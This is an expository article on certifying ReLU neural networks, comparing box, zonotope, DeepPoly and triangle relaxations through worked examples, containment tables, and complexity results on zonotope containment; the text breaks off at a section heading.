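# Comparing box, zonotope and other ReLU relaxations in neural network certification

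## Certifying a ReLU network by enclosing its outputs

Neural network certification, also called verification, means proving statements about everything a trained network can output on a whole region of inputs. Ordinary testing tries only a finite number of those inputs. ReLU networks, the kind considered here, alternate affine layers, which multiply their inputs by learned weights and add constants, with layers that apply ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to each number separately. Each of these numbers is called a neuron. An image classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

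The property that researchers have studied most is robustness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as the demand that small changes to an input should not change the output, and mentions stop signs that a self-driving car can miss after a light touch of vandalism. To make the demand exact, take an input x that the network f correctly puts in class y, and a radius ε. The network is robust at x if

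f(x′)_y − f(x′)_i > 0

for every other class i and every x′ whose coordinates each lie within ε of those of x. This turns a question about classes into one about a minimum. For each wrong class, how small can the difference get on the region? Nobody needs the exact minimum to answer. Any number that provably lies below it will do, as long as that number is itself positive, and most of the work in certification goes into getting a good lower bound cheaply.

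### Exact answers and enclosures

The exact minimum is hard to compute because of the kink in the ReLU. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is an affine function and a linear program finds the minimum, but with k undecided ReLUs there can be 2^k such cases. Robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Given enough time, complete verifiers always end in a proof or a counterexample, but people usually run them with a timeout.

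A faster alternative is to compute a set that contains every output the network can give on the region, then check whether the whole set satisfies the specification. If it does, so do the real outputs, and the proof is valid. If part of the set violates the specification, the offending points may be real outputs or may be there only because the set is too large. The verifier cannot distinguish these cases, so it returns "unknown". The method is therefore sound, meaning it never certifies a network that violates the specification, but incomplete, meaning it may fail to certify one that satisfies it.

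The vocabulary comes from abstract interpretation, a general method for analysing programs. An abstract domain is the family of sets that an analysis can represent, such as all boxes (one interval per neuron, with no relation between neurons). An abstract transformer is a rule that maps a set enclosing an operation's inputs to a set enclosing its outputs. It is sound if the output set contains every value the operation can produce from a point in the input set. Composing sound transformers gives another sound transformer, so an analysis can go through a network layer by layer and end with a set that contains every output the network can produce from the initial set.

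Singh and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, and the region is the square of radius ε = 0.3 around the point (0.3, 0.4), so x₁ lies in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7]. The rest is

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂,
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄),
- o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1.

At the centre, the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the class to certify is 0. Interval arithmetic puts x₃ in [0.1, 1.3]. This range is entirely positive, so the ReLU passes the value on unchanged and no approximation is needed. Such a neuron is called stable. A neuron whose range is entirely negative is also stable, because the ReLU always outputs 0. But x₄ lies in [−0.7, 0.5], which includes both negative and positive values, so it is unstable. For this neuron, the analysis has to replace the ReLU's graph with a convex set that contains it, called a relaxation.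 Box, zonotope and DeepPoly analyses use different sets.

Box analysis continues with x₅ in [0.1, 1.3] and x₆ in [0, 0.5], and gives o₀ ≥ 0.6 and o₁ ≤ 1.6. These bounds don't prove that o₀ is always greater than o₁. Zonotope analysis writes each neuron as a centre plus weighted noise symbols, which range over [−1, 1] and can be shared between neurons. Its separate intervals for o₀ and o₁ don't prove it either. But when Singh and colleagues subtract o₁ from o₀ before computing the bounds, the shared symbols partly cancel and the difference stays above 0.11, which proves that the network is robust on this square.

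The box gives a better lower bound than the zonotope on this network once both are used to bound the difference of the scores. That difference is an affine function of the last hidden layer, o₀ − o₁ = −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5, and its lower bound over the box is −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2. This bound is positive, so the box also proves the result. The value 0.2 is the exact minimum, which the network reaches at x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.7. The zonotope's bound is looser because of x₆. The usual zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU allows x₆ to go down to about −0.29, which no ReLU can output, while the box has a lower limit of 0.

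| Quantity | Exact range | Box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₀ | [0.6, 1.8] | [0.6, 2.3] | [0.56, 2.05] |
| o₁ | [−0.8, 1.6] | [−1.3, 1.6] | [−1.05, 1.64] |
| o₀ − o₁ | [0.2, 1.8] | [0.2, 2.4] | [0.11, 1.9] |

### What "more precise" can mean

In every row of the table, the box has the better bound at one end and the zonotope at the other. Calling one analysis "more precise" can therefore make at least three different claims, and it matters which one a paper makes.

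The most local claim about precision concerns a single ReLU with a fixed input range [l, u]. Each relaxation encloses the ReLU's graph over that range in a set, and one relaxation is more precise than another if its set lies inside the other's. Singh and colleagues use this definition for enclosing sets in general, and this is the single-neuron case.

A more practical claim compares two analyses on the same network, input region and specification. Each analysis, run to the end, gives a single number as its lower bound on the margin, so either one bound is higher, and therefore tighter, or the two are equal. Experiments on trained networks make this comparison, usually by counting how many inputs each analysis certifies.

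One relaxation dominates another if its bounds are at least as tight on every network and every input region. This is the strongest claim one can make in comparing two relaxations. No number of benchmark wins can prove it, but a single network on which the other relaxation gives a tighter bound refutes it. Two relaxations are incomparable if neither dominates the other.

Some pairs of sets are incomparable because inclusion is only a partial order, so neither set has to contain the other. For example, the intervals [0.6, 2.3] and [0.56, 2.05] for o₀ each contain points that the other lacks. We can still compare the lengths of two intervals, or the areas of two sets in the plane. But the set with the smaller area may contain points outside the larger one, and those points may make a particular proof fail.

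The toy network shows that box analysis and this form of zonotope analysis are incomparable, because each proves a true property of the network that the other cannot. The box proves that o₀ − o₁ always exceeds 0.15, since its lower bound is 0.2, while the zonotope returns "unknown". The zonotope proves that o₀ always stays below 2.1, since its upper bound is 2.05, while the box's upper bound is 2.3. Both properties are affine conditions on the outputs, so building each into the last layer gives two networks, one that only the box can certify and one that only the zonotope can.

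If one relaxation's set lies inside another's at a single ReLU, every linear function has bounds at least as tight over the smaller set. Extending this result through later layers also requires that shrinking a transformer's input set never produces an output set that extends outside the original one. Interval arithmetic meets this condition, but some of the standard rules for unstable ReLUs do not, so inclusion at each neuron does not by itself prove that one relaxation dominates the other.

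The best transformer in a domain is the one whose result always lies inside that of every other sound transformer. Boxes have one for a single ReLU, but zonotopes have none for an unstable ReLU because, as Singh and colleagues explain, the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope. When two sound zonotopes each extend outside the other, there may be no sound zonotope contained in both, so people use heuristics to choose between transformers.

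### Deciding whether one zonotope contains another

A computer can easily check whether one set lies inside another when the sets enclose a single ReLU, since they are two-dimensional and have only a few corners. The check is hard for zonotopes that enclose a whole layer, which have as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.

Kulmburg and Althoff (2021) proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm decides it in every case unless P = NP. A point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one disproves containment. Such a point is quick to check, because a linear program can test whether any values of the outer zonotope's noise symbols produce it, but it is hard to find one or show that none exists. The problem remains coNP-complete even when the inner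 set is a cube. Testing whether a box lies in a zonotope is therefore coNP-complete, while testing whether a zonotope lies in a box only requires comparing their ranges in each coordinate.

For a fixed dimension d, zonotope containment can be decided in polynomial time. A zonotope with n generators (the directions that its noise symbols multiply) has on the order of n^(d−1) corners, and one can list them and test each, but the exponent grows with d. *Open Problem*, a 2025 note by Froese and several co-authors for the Conference on Learning Theory, asks whether an algorithm can run in time f(d) times a fixed power of n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that the answer is almost certainly no. Deciding non-containment is W[1]-hard with respect to d, which rules out such an algorithm unless the complexity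 classes FPT and W[1] coincide, and complexity theorists widely believe that they differ.

The proof uses a neural network with one hidden layer and no constants. After rescaling, its output is a sum of terms max(0, wᵢ·x) minus another sum of such terms. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope of all combinations Σ tᵢwᵢ of the weight vectors in the first sum, with each tᵢ between 0 and 1, and let Z⁻ be the same for the second. The maximum of y·x over points y in Z⁺ measures how far Z⁺ extends in direction x. It equals the first sum, because it is reached by setting tᵢ = 1 where wᵢ·x is positive and tᵢ = 0 elsewhere. So the network computes how much further Z⁺ extends than Z⁻ in direction x. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, the output is never positive. Otherwise, a hyperplane separates some point of Z⁺ from Z⁻, and the output is positive in the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing away from Z⁻.

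Determining whether a network can ever give a positive output is a certification problem. Deciding which of two enclosing zonotopes is tighter can therefore be as hard as certifying a network with one hidden layer, and people use enclosures to avoid such problems.

To show that this question is hard, Froese and colleagues encode a graph problem in a network. Each vertex of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to find k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. For each colour, the network computes a function with a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of every vertex of that colour. For each pair of colours, it computes a function of the two inputs' sum, with a spike of height 1 at every sum that belongs to an edge. These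 functions all equal 1 together only when the inputs are the numbers of k vertices that solve the problem. The output is then k + k(k−1)/2, and if the graph has no solution, the output is always at least 1 lower. Subtracting a threshold turns this gap into a question about positive outputs, and one extra input removes the constants. The resulting dimension is k + 1, which grows only in step with k, so the known W[1]-hardness of the graph problem carries over to the zonotope problem.

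Froese and colleagues also concluded in the paper that listing all the corners is essentially optimal, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts the proof and the simpler ones that followed within days. As far as anyone knows, a markedly faster method than listing corners may therefore exist. The coNP-completeness and W[1]-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis and still hold. However, the hypothesis did imply that FPT and W[1] differ, so there is now one less reason to believe that they do.

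Zonotope containment can be tested approximately. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a point of the inner zonotope outside the outer one or reports, with a small chance of error, that the inner one fits once the outer one is enlarged by a factor proportional to √(d/log d), where d is the dimension. Eisenbrand and colleagues know of no better factor, even when both zonotopes are given explicitly. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the square root is about 12, before multiplying by the constant, so the test is far too coarse to rank two relaxations whose bounds differ by a few per cent.

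## The sets that box, zonotope, DeepPoly and triangle relaxations draw around one ReLU

An unstable ReLU has an input x with l ≤ x ≤ u, where l < 0 < u, and an output y = max(0, x). Its graph consists of two line segments, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one of slope 1 from (0, 0) to (u, u). A relaxation is sound if it contains both segments. Since relaxations are convex, it is enough that they contain the three points (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

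### Lines above and below the graph

A line that stays above the graph must have height at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u. The lowest such line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). This is the chord,

y = u(x − l)/(u − l).

The chord's slope, u/(u − l), lies strictly between 0 and 1. Because the ReLU is convex, the chord lies on or above its graph over the whole range. Every other linear upper bound lies on or above the chord there, so the chord is the single best one.

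No single lower line is best for every x. Every line y = λx with λ between 0 and 1 touches the graph at the origin and never rises above it, and any other line below the graph lies on or below one of these. A larger λ gives a tighter bound for positive x and a looser one for negative x. The line with λ = 0 is exact for negative x but too low by u at x = u, while the line with λ = 1 is exact for positive x but too low by −l at x = l. Most of the differences between the relaxations below come from the choice of lower line.

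### Box and triangle

The box uses only the separate ranges of x and y:

l ≤ x ≤ u and 0 ≤ y ≤ u.

The range for y is exact because the ReLU never decreases, so its outputs run from ReLU(l) = 0 to ReLU(u) = u. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) write in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that box analysis recovers the exact output interval of a ReLU but captures no relation between input and output. For each x, the box allows every y from 0 to u, including y = u at x = l, where the real output is 0.

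The triangle relaxation uses the chord above and both extreme lines below:

max(0, x) ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation has corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which any sound relaxation must contain. A convex set that contains three points also contains the triangle between them, so the triangle lies inside every other sound convex relaxation of the neuron. The triangle needs two lower bounds, while faster analyses keep only one.

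### Affine forms and the zonotope's parallelogram

The centre and weighted noise symbols that zonotope analysis keeps for each neuron make up an affine form,

x̂ = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₙεₙ,

where the α's are known numbers. The range of the neuron is α₀ plus or minus |α₁| + … + |αₙ|, because each symbol can independently take whichever of the values −1 and 1 is worse. If two neurons have a symbol in common, it has the same value in both, and in this way the zonotope records how they vary together. Additions and multiplications by constants act on the coefficients one at a time and lose nothing.

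In the earlier example network, the inputs are x₁ = 0.3 + 0.3ε₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.3ε₂. The unstable neuron's input is their difference, x₄ = −0.1 + 0.3ε₁ − 0.3ε₂, with range [−0.7, 0.5].

The ReLU is not affine, so its output has no exact affine form when the neuron is unstable. The usual approximation multiplies the input's form by some slope λ and covers the remaining error with a constant and a new noise symbol:

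ŷ = λx̂ + c/2 + (c/2)ε_new.

As ε_new goes from −1 to 1 with x fixed, y goes from λx to λx + c. The set is a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two sides of slope λ.

The lower edge is sound for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper edge has to pass on or above both (l, 0) and (u, u), so the smallest sound height is

c = max(−λl, (1 − λ)u).

As λ increases, −λl grows and (1 − λ)u shrinks, and the two are equal at λ = u/(u − l). For smaller slopes, the upper edge passes through (u, u) and leaves a gap above (l, 0). For larger slopes, it passes through (l, 0) and leaves a gap above (u, u), so the parallelogram also allows outputs greater than u. The upper edge passes through both points only at λ = u/(u − l), where it is the chord.

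Setting λ = 0 gives c = u and horizontal edges, which is exactly the box. At the other extreme, λ = 1 gives the parallelogram x ≤ y ≤ x − l. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced the slope in between, u/(u − l), as the one with the smallest area. Their verifier is called DeepZ, and its rule for an unstable ReLU is

ŷ = λx̂ + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

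The parallelogram has corners (l, ul/(u − l)), (l, 0), (u, u) and (u, u²/(u − l)), so the output range is [ul/(u − l), u], whose lower end is always negative.

Other verifiers use the same set. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that has the same coefficients and also adds one noise symbol per unstable ReLU. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) equates the DeepZ zonotope with a relaxation by Wong and Kolter, if their lower line has slope u/(u − l) and the zonotope keeps a coordinate for the input of each ReLU. Implementations usually drop that coordinate after computing the output, but the noise symbols preserve the relation to earlier neurons.

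For x₄ in the example, λ is about 0.417 and μ about 0.146, so the neuron after it has the form

x₆ = 0.104 + 0.125ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.146ε₃,

whose lowest value is the −0.29 mentioned earlier. The symbols ε₁ and ε₂ of the two inputs are still there, with smaller coefficients. They also occur in the other hidden neuron, and this is the reason for the cancellation in the difference of the scores: ε₁ has coefficient 0.425 in o₀ and 0.475 in o₁, but only −0.05 in o₀ − o₁. With λ = 0, the form would have been x₆ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₃, with the exact range [0, 0.5] and no trace of ε₁ or ε₂.

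### DeepPoly's single lower line

DeepPoly bounds each neuron by one linear expression from above and one from below, which need not be parallel. For an unstable ReLU, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use the chord above and a line y = λx below. They prove that any λ in [0, 1] is sound, but their analysis chooses only between 0 and 1, separately for each neuron. To study these two options one at a time, Baader and colleagues fix the choice for the whole network and call the results DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1. They also note that DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN.

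DeepPoly-0 is the set 0 ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with corners (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u). DeepPoly-1 is the set x ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with corners (l, l), (l, 0) and (u, u). Both sets are triangles, but "triangle relaxation" refers to their intersection, which has both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per neuron because the analysis later substitutes bounds into one another, and keeping both would produce exponentially many expressions.

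DeepPoly also stores an interval for each neuron. With the lower line y = 0, this interval is [0, u]. With the lower line y = x, it is [l, u], even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh and colleagues explain that their transformers depend on every point that satisfies the linear bounds also lying in the stored intervals. The line y = x allows the point (l, l), which [0, u] would exclude, so the interval has to go down to l.

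### Which sets contain which

In the table below, "yes" means the row's set lies inside the column's set. Any other entry is a point in the row's set but not in the column's.

| | Box | DeepZ | DeepPoly-0 | DeepPoly-1 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | – | (l, u) | (l, u) | (l, u) | (l, u) |
| DeepZ | (l, ul/(u − l)) | – | (l, ul/(u − l)) | (u, u²/(u − l)) | (l, ul/(u − l)) |
| DeepPoly-0 | yes | (u, 0) | – | (u, 0) | (u, 0) |
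| DeepPoly-1 | (l, l) | (l, l) | (l, l) | – | (l, l) |
| Triangle | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

On the range [−1, 1], the points in the table are (−1, 1), (−1, −0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). They are all corners of their sets, and the same pattern holds whenever l < 0 < u.

The triangle lies inside the other four sets. Among those four, DeepPoly-0 lies inside the box, and the other five pairs are incomparable.

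Albarghouthi calls the zonotope's parallelogram incomparable with the box because the parallelogram includes negative outputs and the box does not. This shows only that the parallelogram does not lie inside the box. Incomparability also requires that the box not lie inside the parallelogram, which is true because the box contains points above the chord, such as its upper left corner (l, u), and the DeepZ parallelogram excludes all of them.

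A zonotope cannot have the chord as its upper edge and the line y = 0 as its lower edge, because these lines are not parallel. A zonotope is unchanged by a half-turn about its centre, so each edge has a parallel edge on the opposite side. If the upper edge is the chord, the lower edge also has slope u/(u − l). It must not pass above the origin, so at x = l its height is at most ul/(u − l), which is negative. If the lower edge is the line y = 0, the upper edge is horizontal and its height is at least u.

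DeepPoly-0 has this pair of lines, which is why it lies inside the box. Singh and colleagues remark that the zonotope domain cannot represent either of DeepPoly's two sets. But DeepPoly-0 is looser than DeepZ at x = u, where it allows every output from 0 to u, whereas DeepZ allows none below u²/(u − l). The difference is large when u is large compared with −l. On the range [−1, 9], for example, the lower bound at x = 9 is 0 for DeepPoly-0 and 8.1 for DeepZ.

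The same trade-off makes any two members of the λ family incomparable. If λ₁ < λ₂, the point (u, λ₁u) belongs only to the parallelogram of slope λ₁, and the point (l, λ₂l) only to that of slope λ₂. Albarghouthi observes that designing transformers is an art in richer domains, which offer infinitely many shapes and make it hard to predict which will do well. For boxes, [0, u] is the only reasonable choice.

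### From a missing inclusion to a missing proof

Verifiers use these relaxations to bound linear functions. Because the sets are convex, if one contains a point that another excludes, the two give different bounds on at least one linear function.

Let A and B be two of the relaxations, and suppose that A contains a point p outside B. A basic theorem of convex geometry then provides a straight line with all of B on one side, possibly touching the line, and p strictly on the other. In symbols, there are numbers a, b and t such that ax + by ≤ t for every point of B, while the left side is greater than t at p. The ReLU's graph lies inside B, so

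ax + b·ReLU(x) ≤ t

holds for every input in the range. An analysis that uses B proves this inequality, because the maximum over B is at most t. An analysis that uses A does not, because its maximum over A is greater than t. If the sets are incomparable, B also contains a point outside A, and the same argument gives a true inequality that only A proves.

One set lies inside another exactly when it gives bounds at least as tight in every direction. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, use this fact to compare zonotopes centred at the origin. The largest value of a linear function over such a zonotope is a sum of absolute values, so one zonotope lies inside another exactly when its sum is no larger than the other's for every linear function.

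For the input range [−1, 1], the DeepZ coefficients are λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. With x̂ = ε₁, this gives ŷ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, whose range [−0.5, 1] is wider than the exact range [0, 1] that the box gives. For ReLU(x) − x, the DeepZ form is 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, whose range [−0.5, 1] is narrower than the box's [−1, 2], because the box treats the two terms as unrelated. The exact range is [0, 1], since ReLU(x) − x equals ReLU(−x).

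So the box proves that ReLU(x) > −0.25 and DeepZ does not, while DeepZ proves that ReLU(x) − x < 1.5 and the box does not. A third function, 2·ReLU(x) − x, helps compare DeepZ with the two forms of DeepPoly. It equals |x|, so its exact range is also [0, 1]. In the DeepZ form, ε₁ cancels and leaves 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so DeepZ gets this range exactly.

| Function on [−1, 1] | Exact | Box | DeepZ | DeepPoly-0 | DeepPoly-1 | Triangle |
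|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − x | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2·ReLU(x) − x | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

In all five incomparable pairs, each relaxation gives the tighter range in at least one row of the table. DeepPoly-0 never gives a looser range than the box, and the triangle always gives the exact range.

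A network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1), can compute all of these functions. The second neuron's input is never negative, so the neuron is stable and outputs exactly x + 1. An affine output layer can then combine the two neurons into any function of the form ax + b·ReLU(x) + t. If two analyses give incomparable sets around one ReLU, each can therefore certify a small network that the other cannot.

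### The conflict is between transformers

A box can beat a zonotope, even though zonotopes include every box and other sets too. In *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot write a variable known to lie in [a, b] as (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)ε, where the symbol ε occurs nowhere else. Doing this for every coordinate expresses any box as a zonotope.

The zonotope domain is thus at least as expressive as the box domain, but neither ReLU transformer is always more precise than the other. A zonotope analysis could apply the slope λ = 0 at an unstable ReLU and get the interval [0, u] as a zonotope. The negative outputs come from the different rule that DeepZ applies, not from the zonotope domain.

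*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes a verifier that uses the slope-0 rule, called Hybrid Box, or HBox. HBox handles affine layers exactly, as zonotopes do, and replaces each unstable ReLU by a box. This gives tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic on, for example, a network from Albarghouthi that computes −x and then adds x. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1], while the affine forms cancel and give exactly 0.

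*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* compares four relaxations and describes only HBox as strictly tighter than box analysis. Baader and colleagues describe DeepPoly-0 and the triangle as strictly more precise than box analysis too. The two statements are compatible because the four relaxations don't include the triangle, or DeepPoly-0 on its own. They include the usual form of DeepPoly, which can pick the lower line y = x at some neurons and so allow negative outputs that the box excludes.

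### Why there is no best zonotope

No zonotope combines the advantages of the rules with slope 0 and slope u/(u − l). Such a zonotope would have to contain the ReLU's graph and lie inside both the box and the DeepZ parallelogram, which is impossible however many noise symbols it uses.

Suppose that a zonotope contained the ReLU's graph and lay inside both the box and DeepZ. Because it contains (l, 0) and (u, u), which are opposite corners of the box, its ranges are [l, u] for x and [0, u] for y, and its centre is ((l + u)/2, u/2). A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it also contains the mirror image of the origin, (l + u, u). At x = l + u, the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u) has height u²/(u − l), which is less than u. The mirror image therefore lies above the chord and outside DeepZ, which contradicts the assumption. On [−1, 1], the centre is (0, 0.5) and the mirror image is (0, 1),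 where the chord has height 0.5.

A best abstraction of a set S is an element of the domain that contains S and lies inside every other element that contains S. By the argument above, the graph of an unstable ReLU has no best abstraction among zonotopes. It does have minimal ones, such as DeepZ, which contain the graph but no smaller zonotope that also contains it. Any zonotope inside DeepZ that contains the graph has its centre at x = (l + u)/2 and some height h. The mirror image of the origin through the centre, (l + u, 2h), must not lie above the chord, so 2h is at most u²/(u − l). The mirror image of (l, 0), which is (u, 2h), must not lie below the lower edge, so 2h is at least u²/(u − l). This fixes the centre, and the mirror images of (l, 0) and (u, u) are then the other two corners of DeepZ, so the zonotope is DeepZ itself.

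Many domains have a best abstraction of every set. According to *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), intervals and octagons (which bound sums and differences of pairs of variables) have a function that returns this abstraction, while zonotopes and convex polyhedra do not. Polyhedra lack one only because of curved sets such as a disc, which a polygon with more sides can always fit more closely. A ReLU's graph consists of two line segments and has a best polyhedron, the triangle, but no best zonotope.

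Program analysis researchers faced this problem long before anyone applied zonotopes to neural networks. A ReLU is equivalent to a small program that returns x if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A branch-by-branch analysis intersects the current set with x ≥ 0 for one branch and x < 0 for the other, processes each branch, and then encloses the two results in one set, an operation called a join. For zonotopes, neither the intersection nor the join has a best result.

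In *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) state that, in general, there is no best zonotope containing the intersection of two others. They keep the affine forms and add constraints on the noise symbols in a simpler domain, such as intervals. On a short program with two branches and an exact output range of [0, 3], intervals, octagons, polyhedra and plain zonotopes all give a range at least as wide as [0, 102], while zonotopes with interval constraints on the symbols give [0, 9.72].

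For joins, Goubault and Putot show that two elements of their zonotope domain may have several minimal enclosing elements and no least one. They give the following pair, each with two variables (x, y):

- X = (1 + 2ε₁, −1 + ε₁ − 2ε₂),
- Y = (3 + ε₁, 1 + 2ε₁ − ε₂).

One minimal enclosure bounds x by [−1, 5], y by [−5, 5] and y − x by [−5, 1]. Another has tighter ranges for x and y, [−1, 4] and [−4, 4], but a looser bound on y − x, [−5, 2]. The box likewise has better separate ranges than DeepZ but a looser bound on the difference.

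Their earlier paper, *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008), finds this even for one variable, because it compares affine forms by their symbols as well as their ranges. Some pairs of forms have a continuous family of minimal enclosures, while others, such as ε₁ and 2ε_U, have none. Here ε_U is a special symbol for the error made by joins.

AI², the first verifier to use zonotopes on neural networks, handled the ReLU with a general-purpose join. Singh and colleagues designed the DeepZ formula to replace that join, and AI² was significantly slower and less precise than DeepZ in their experiments on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A closed formula avoids the search for a good join, but its result is still only one of many possible zonotopes.

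Comparing zonotopes as sets in the plane also leaves out something that an analysis needs. Zones, which bound single variables and differences of two variables, always have a best abstraction, and *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) gives the recipe: take the exact maximum of every variable and every difference. For an unstable ReLU this yields

l ≤ x ≤ u, 0 ≤ y ≤ u and 0 ≤ y − x ≤ −l,

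which is a parallelogram with corners (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, u) and (l + u, u). It is centrally symmetric, so it is also a zonotope, and it lies strictly inside the box. On [−1, 1], it gives the exact range [0, 1] for both ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x. It is still incomparable with DeepZ, because it gives [0, 2] for |x|.

Affine forms cannot use this set directly, although it looks strictly better than the box. Its edges are horizontal or have slope 1, so describing it on [−1, 1] takes two new symbols, with x = 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.5η₂. The rest of the network still uses the original form x = ε₁, and nothing connects ε₁ with η₁ and η₂. This leaves only y = 0.5 + 0.5η₂, the same form that the box rule gives, so the bound on y − x returns to [−1, 2].

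Goubault and Putot illustrate the same loss with a function on [−1, 1] that returns x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise. The form ε₁ + η₁ encloses its output and shows that the output differs from the input by at most 1. A smaller parallelogram also encloses the function's graph, but writing it down takes two new symbols, and the computed range of the difference between output and input grows to [−3, 3]. Their definition of "smaller" therefore requires both inclusion and that the symbols for the program's inputs keep their meaning. Singh and colleagues similarly restrict their optimality theorem for DeepZ to approximations that change the affine form of y and leave all the others, including that of x, unchanged.

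## Why the smallest area is only a local criterion

An unstable ReLU has many sound relaxations, and no single zonotope is best, so a verifier needs a rule for choosing one. DeepZ and DeepPoly both choose the candidate with the smallest area in the plane of the neuron's input x and output y. The area depends only on the bounds l and u on x, so this rule takes very little computation, but the choice does not depend on what the later layers do with y.

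### The minimal-area theorem

The zonotope's parallelogram with edges of slope λ has the same height everywhere. Multiplying its smallest sound height, max(−λl, (1 − λ)u), by the width u − l gives the area

- (1 − λ)u(u − l) for λ up to u/(u − l),
- −λl(u − l) for larger λ.

The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the area is smallest where they meet. This happens at the DeepZ slope u/(u − l), where the area is −ul. Singh and colleagues prove this for slopes between 0 and 1 in the paper that introduced DeepZ. Slopes outside that range give a larger area, because the height exceeds u for slopes below 0 and −l for slopes above 1, while DeepZ's height of −ul/(u − l) is smaller than both u and −l.

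The box has slope 0 and area u(u − l). On the range [−1, 9] that is 90, against 9 for DeepZ.

DeepZ shares the smallest possible area for a zonotope relaxation, −ul, with at least one other zonotope. The triangle relaxation has area −ul/2, and a centrally symmetric set that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area, so no zonotope relaxation can have an area smaller than −ul. The parallelogram that comes from bounding x, y and y − x separately also has area −ul. Neither it nor the DeepZ zonotope contains the other, so relaxations with equal areas can give very different bounds.

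### Area as an average gap

Dividing the area by u − l gives the average vertical gap between the upper and lower edges, which is the average uncertainty about y if every x in the range counts equally. When both edges are straight lines, this average equals the gap at the midpoint, x = (l + u)/2. In *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) use this fact to identify the linear bounds of least area for activation functions in general as those that are tightest at the midpoint.

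For DeepPoly, the midpoint makes the calculation short. The upper line is always the chord, whose height there is u/2, and the lower line y = λx has height λ(l + u)/2. The area is therefore

(u − l)(u − λ(l + u))/2,

which is linear in λ. A linear function on [0, 1] has its minimum at an end, so the area rule never favours a slope in between. Slope 0 gives u(u − l)/2 and slope 1 gives −l(u − l)/2. Singh and colleagues accordingly take slope 0 when u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise. Near u = −l, a tiny change in either limit flips the slope from 0 to 1, which matters when a verifier is part of training.

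At u = −l the areas are equal, so choosing slope 0 is only a tie-break. A proof can depend on this choice, as in an example from Singh and colleagues. The network has two inputs in [−1, 1], and its first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both neurons have the input range [−2, 2], so either slope gives area 4. The margin to certify is ReLU(a + b) + 1. With slope 0, the lower bound on a + b is 0, so the next ReLU is stable and the margin is at least 1.

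With slope 1, the lower bound on a + b is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while the upper bound is 3. The next ReLU now looks unstable, with range [−2, 3]. The area rule gives it slope 1 as well, the lower bound on the margin drops to −1, and the proof fails.

### What the later layers do with the neuron

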